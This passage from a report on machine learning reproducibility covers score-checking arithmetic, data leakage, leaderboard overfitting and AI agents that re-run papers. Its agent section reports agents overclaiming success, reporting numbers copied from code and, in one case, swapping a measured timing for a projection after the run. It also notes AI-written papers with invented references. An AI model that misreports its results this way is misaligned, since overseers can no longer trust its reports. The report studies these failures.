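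Kovács and Fazekas (2021), in *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation*, tested whether the scores in 100 papers were calculated over the whole image or only over the camera's field of view. About 30% of the scores fitted neither method. Each of the rest fitted only one, and the method varied, so papers had ranked programs by scores that were not comparable. Kovács and Fazekas then converted the whole-image scores and published a corrected ranking. Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026), in *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, cite the result as inconsistencies in about 30% of papers, but the original figure is a share of scores.

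Reproducing published results can also reveal data leakage. Several groups had reported almost perfect predictions of premature birth from the uterus's electrical signals, using 38 recordings from early births and 262 from others. A group that included Kovács reproduced 11 of these papers and traced the scores to artificial early-birth examples, which researchers had added to balance the classes. These examples closely resembled the real ones, and researchers probably generated them before splitting the data, which would have put near-copies of test examples in the training set.

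Arithmetic leads to the same conclusion in one of these papers, which reports an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity (the share of negatives that the classifier gets right) of 97.33%. Accuracy is the average of the other two, weighted by the size of each class. The paper mentions raising the number of positives to 244, and only that number gives the published accuracy:

With 38 positives: (38 × 91.39% + 262 × 97.33%) / 300 = 96.58%

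With 244 positives: (244 × 91.39% + 262 × 97.33%) / 506 = 94.47%

This calculation is approximate because the paper averaged its scores over five parts of the data. Fazekas and Kovács therefore checked all 918 ways of dividing the 38 positive and 262 negative recordings into five parts, and none matched the reported scores. When they assumed 244 positives instead of 38, they found an arrangement that did.

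They also looked at the ten most cited papers in a survey of programs that classify photographs of skin lesions. Seven gave enough detail to test. Two passed, and three had one to three odd sets of scores each, probably misprints. Another had weighted its metrics in an unusual way. In the last, all 20 sets of scores were impossible, some because the accuracy was higher than both the sensitivity and the specificity, even though accuracy is a weighted average of the two. Later papers often copied scores from these last two papers for their own comparisons.

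Several members of Destefanis's group had used a similar tool on 49 papers about predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and found demonstrable errors in 22 (45%). They couldn't tell whether some of the others had errors, because the papers left out too much. Their new audit of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 suggests that this remains a problem, since almost half gave too little information for another group to reproduce them easily. They also counted 427 faults in design and reporting, and only one paper had none, but most such faults don't make a score wrong.

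### Testing the scoring program

Anyone with the code can run it on data for which the right result is known. For example, they can randomly shuffle the labels of the whole dataset, then train and test as usual. The examples no longer predict the labels, so a classifier should do no better than guessing.

This would have exposed both faults in the gzip paper. With random labels and two classes of equal size, the lenient rule for ties would have given 75% instead of 50%. On the Filipino data, each text would still have been its own nearest neighbour, so the accuracy would have stayed near 100% at k = 1. The test would have missed the IMDB bug, though, because that bug amplified real evidence in the reviews, and random labels leave no evidence to amplify. (Bingyu and Arefyev confirmed that bug by shuffling which halves went together.)

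A useful test of a ranking metric is to evaluate a model that gives every candidate the same score. ConvKB's evaluation code would have given such a model a perfect result. Another easy test is to change the order of the test file, which led Mesnil and colleagues to reject the 92.6% they had measured for Paragraph Vector.

Giving each example an identifier and joining files by identifier, never by line number, is safer still. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, found a mismatch like the IMDB one in his own study of AI models that write reports on chest X-rays. Some results were missing. His program dropped the gaps separately for each model and prompt, then matched the remaining results by position, so it sometimes compared results for different patients or findings. With proper matching, the number of significant differences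 between pairs rose from 18 to 20 out of 45. The effect was small this time, but he could not have detected a large one from the output.

### Released code and predictions

Released code helped outsiders find the IMDB, gzip and knowledge graph errors, but only once somebody read it or changed it.

Most papers now release some of their materials. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe and colleagues, September 2026) used a language model to check what was available for 687 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. It found code, data and a trained model for 33% of them, code and data but no trained model for 44%, and no code for 13%. The rest were not experimental or depended on material that outsiders couldn't get.

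Released code often differs from the paper. Wang and colleagues had AI agents compare the two for the 36 conference papers in *ReproBridge* and recorded 238 contradictions, which affected 669 of the 1,463 scores in that study. One paper gives a learning rate ten times smaller than the one in its code. In another project, the released program gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. A model's loss, a measure of error, was 8.898 with that program and 2.288 after a repair. The paper reports 2.303, so the fault was in the code rather than the published figure. A failed re-run is therefore weak evidence against a score until somebody finds the cause.

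Kozłowski could recompute his corrected table from the saved files, but the table did not describe the experiment he had reported. He had meant to compare two prompts, but all 60 requests to one of the models, Claude, had used the same third prompt. Four X-rays had also reached the models with black and white reversed. He withdrew the claims about how well the models performed and what effect the prompts had.

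Researchers can also publish their system's answer for every test example. The file is small, and it lets others recompute the metric, run a significance test and, if it includes the raw scores, try another tie rule. Researchers who copy translation scores usually can't run such a test. On IMDB, these files would have sharpened the comparison between a combination and its parts. The combination's logit is a sum, so when both parts point to the wrong class, the combination is almost always wrong too. A reader with both parts' answers could have counted the reviews that both got wrong. A count well above 645, the combination's published number of mistakes, would have been close to proof of a fault. Such files don't help detect leakage from the test set into training or a badly tuned baseline.

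### Leaderboards with hidden test answers

Contest organisers can avoid many of these problems by keeping the test labels secret. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, publishes the test examples without their labels and scores the predictions that contestants upload.

Hidden labels would have prevented the inflated gzip scores, because a program without access to the answers can't use them to break ties. They would probably also have prevented the IMDB bug, because an organiser hiding the labels would not sort the reviews by label. A leaderboard operator's own scoring program can still be faulty, as Hugging Face's was for LLaMA. Hidden labels also don't show whether researchers tuned the baselines properly.

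A leaderboard that keeps its test labels secret needs money and staff for as long as it is open. The method also doesn't work for the many benchmarks whose labels are already public, such as IMDB. Even when the labels are secret, contestants who have the test examples can label them by hand. Testers such as CAISI avoid this by keeping the questions secret too, but they have to run every model themselves.

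The remaining weakness is repeated submission. Each score tells a contestant something about the hidden labels. To limit the damage, Kaggle scores uploads on one part of the test set during the contest, for a public leaderboard, and uses the other part for the final ranking. The final ranking is then fairly safe, but the public one can still be misleading. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how a contestant could climb it without looking at the data, if the task is to answer yes or no:

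1. Upload many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each example, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and upload the result.

Each kept list happens to be right slightly more often than chance on the public part, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 random lists and 4,000 public examples, the final list would get about 61% of the public examples right but still 50% of the private ones. Honest contestants unintentionally do something similar whenever they keep changes that happened to raise their score.

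Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits what each upload reveals. The operator picks a step size and keeps one published error rate for each team. The operator's program computes each new upload's error rate in private. If the new rate is lower than the team's published rate by more than one step, the program rounds it to the nearest step and publishes it. Otherwise the team gets its old rate again. The table shows an invented example with a step of one percentage point.

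| Upload | Actual error rate | Needed for a change | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3% | – | 20% |
| 2 | 19.6% | Below 19% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.7% | Below 19% | 19% |
| 4 | 18.2% | Below 18% | 19% |
| 5 | 17.6% | Below 18% | 18% |

Upload 2 was better than upload 1, but the team never finds out. The random lists in the attack mostly score within a point or two of 50%, so very few would change the published figure, and the contestant would have almost no lists to combine in a vote.

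Blum and Hardt also proved bounds on how far a published score can be from the true one. With k uploads and n test examples, the possible error under Kaggle's method grows like √(k/n), and under the Ladder it is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 100 uploads to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 10 and the second by about 1.26. They proved that no method can do better than about √(log k / n), so a method better than the Ladder may be possible.

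A fixed step is hard to choose before a contest starts, so a second version of the Ladder sets the step itself, as the standard error of the difference between the new upload and the team's best one. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 10% of 3,600 examples, the step is √0.1 / √3,600, or about 0.5 percentage points. Blum and Hardt ran this version on 1,785 real uploads by 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. But that contest had little overfitting, so the test showed only that the Ladder did no harm there. The evidence that it helps comes from simulated attacks.

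Contestants can get around it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one published score for each rank instead of one for each team, which makes extra accounts useless.

They also point out that researchers who use a public test set only to check whether a new method clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder. This may partly explain why the best methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet kept their order when other researchers built new test sets.

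### Reproduction by AI agents

AI agents can now do some of the slow work of re-running other people's experiments. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one result in advance, from the experiment that needs the least computing but still supports the paper's main claim, and set a tolerance and a limit on computing time. One paper reports 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images, and the agent has to run the experiment and get within the tolerance of that figure.

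Agents have the published score, so they could simply report it. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 5, traces every number back to the run that produced it and treats the agent's report as unproven. A number copied from the paper or written directly into the code scores zero. Human graders marked the same runs without seeing the model's marks and mostly agreed with them.

| What the paper's authors released | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
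|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The best agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the first two rows and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in the last. The four agents together succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so these rates are weak evidence of how the strongest agents available in late 2026 would perform.

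The agents were poor judges of their own work. They claimed success 128 times. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions, of which 10 held up, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 but succeeded in 27. In 63 attempts, the main fault was that the agent reimplemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's figures. Agents measured the wrong released file or model in 38 attempts, and in 9 they reported a number that came with the code. Most failed attempts stopped long before the budget ran out, after using 29% of it on average.

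The agent's attempts to reproduce 100 papers cost $66 per confirmed reproduction, so checking every paper at a conference this way is affordable. But a failed attempt would not show that the paper is wrong. In 76 attempts the agent ran the right experiment and got a different result, and Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the difference came from the agent, chance or the paper. No person tried the same papers on the same computers for comparison.

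In *ReproBridge* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues studied how much agents depend on good materials. They used only the 1,029 scores that people had already confirmed, so a failure points to the agent or the materials. Claude Opus 5 first worked through each paper's code, then produced a repaired version, instructions for installing the required software, a script to start each experiment, and a guide explaining every choice. Four models then attempted the same scores in new sessions, with either the original code or the improved package. OpenAI's Codex audited the first round of attempts, and the last column shows how many results it rejected because the agent had not properly measured them, even though they matched the paper's figures.

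| Model | Success with original code | Success with improved package | Matching results rejected (original code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 43 of 961 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 51 of 838 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 63 of 805 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 173 of 869 |

These rates are much higher than in *RECLAIM*, but the models are different, and Wang and colleagues had removed every score that people could not reproduce. Making the packages cost about $140 per paper but made later attempts cheaper. They estimate that the savings would cover this cost after 8 to 13 rounds with the three Claude models and about 76 with Gemini, which was much cheaper to begin with. Few papers will be re-run that many times, so the higher success rate is the better argument for the packages.

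The last column matters most for anyone who wants to use agents as checkers. With the original code, almost one in ten matching results was not a valid measurement. In one case, a timed pass through the training data took 32.5 seconds, but after the run ended the agent edited the files and reported 206 seconds, its own projection for the full dataset. The true figure would also have passed, so the substitution was visible only in the logs.

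AI auditors miss some invalid results. Two people checked 818 outcomes and found 39 invalid ones. Codex had caught 31 of them and Claude 24, and each had wrongly rejected four valid results. Claude also accepted all 961 matching results from Opus 5, while Codex rejected 43 of them.

In both studies, a replication succeeds if it matches the published score, so a faithful re-run of the 2019 IMDB code would have passed despite its error. Agents are more likely to expose that sort of error by comparing the code with the paper, which is how they found the 238 contradictions.

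AI agents also write papers, and their scores need checking too. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, examined 75 papers written by five automated research systems. They re-ran each submitted program and compared the result with the score in the paper. The scores matched in only 42% of the worst system's papers. In another system's papers, up to 21% of the references were to works that don't exist. Their own system, also called ScientistOne, had no invented references, and all 12 of its testable scores were right. A system can be expected to do well on an audit its own developers designed, but re-running the program is an objective check that anyone could repeat.

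### Where a correction can go

Finding an error helps later readers only if they hear about it. The ACL Anthology lets authors replace a paper with a corrected version, as Thongtan and Phienthrakul did. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the largest machine learning conferences have nothing comparable. They have no editors who can withdraw a paper after acceptance and no way for others to attach a correction, so corrections depend on the authors.

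Authors who correct a paper also have to correct its copies. After Kozłowski fixed his manuscript, his project's public archive still contained the old tables, figures and model names.

Critics outside the original team have a few places to publish. The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP invites papers on simple baselines that do suspiciously well, invalid comparisons, and published results that change with the hardware or the random starting point. Its 2024 proceedings, *The 5th Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP*, report 32 submissions and 19 accepted papers. They give the acceptance rate as 57.5%, but 19 out of 32 is 59.4%. Judging by the titles, most of the 19 either compare existing methods or report that a new idea did not work, and few re-examine a particular published result.

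The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge began when Pineau and colleagues invited people to reproduce papers submitted to the 2018 ICLR conference, and it has since become a conference of its own. The journal TMLR also publishes reproductions and marks them with a certificate. In a similar challenge in 2026, AI agents tried to reproduce papers from the ICML conference. Salunkhe and colleagues report that a language model judged the results, with instructions not to trust the agents' own assessments, and that the organisers checked every claim that a paper was wrong.

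Schaeffer and colleagues think critiques are published in outlets that are too obscure. They point to one in the online journal *Distill* that has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises. They also note that readers of Paragraph Vector, which has nearly 14,000 citations, have to piece together comments from across the internet to learn that its second author could not reproduce the results. In another of their examples, a researcher found that the baseline for a new training method was badly tuned, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it.

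"Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a 'Refutations and Critiques' Track" proposes that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open such a track, with the same prestige as the main one. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is correct, constructive and about something that matters, and the criticised paper's authors could respond. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it concerns. Besides failed reproductions, the track would accept critiques of papers whose numbers are right but whose conclusions are wrong. As a precedent, the proposal cites the datasets and benchmarks track, which NeurIPS created because its main track gave researchers too little reason to work on them.

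One objection to a separate track for critiques is that the main tracks already accept important critiques and have given one an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers have a harder time there, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work under attack and sometimes have ties to it. They admit that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. They also wrote several of the critiques they cite, so they would benefit from the track.

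The track could also attract petty or hostile submissions, or campaigns against well-known researchers. The review criteria and the right of reply are meant to prevent this. Critiques can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of a team that challenged a defence against attacks on image classifiers, then had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments.

The link from a paper to its critique is probably the most useful part of the plan for benchmark scores, since it would lead readers of the Paragraph Vector paper, for example, to the objection. But reviewers would weigh how influential the criticised work is, so a wrong score in a little-known paper might not qualify, even if later papers have copied it into their tables. It is unclear whether any of the three conferences has adopted the proposal since it appeared in June 2025.
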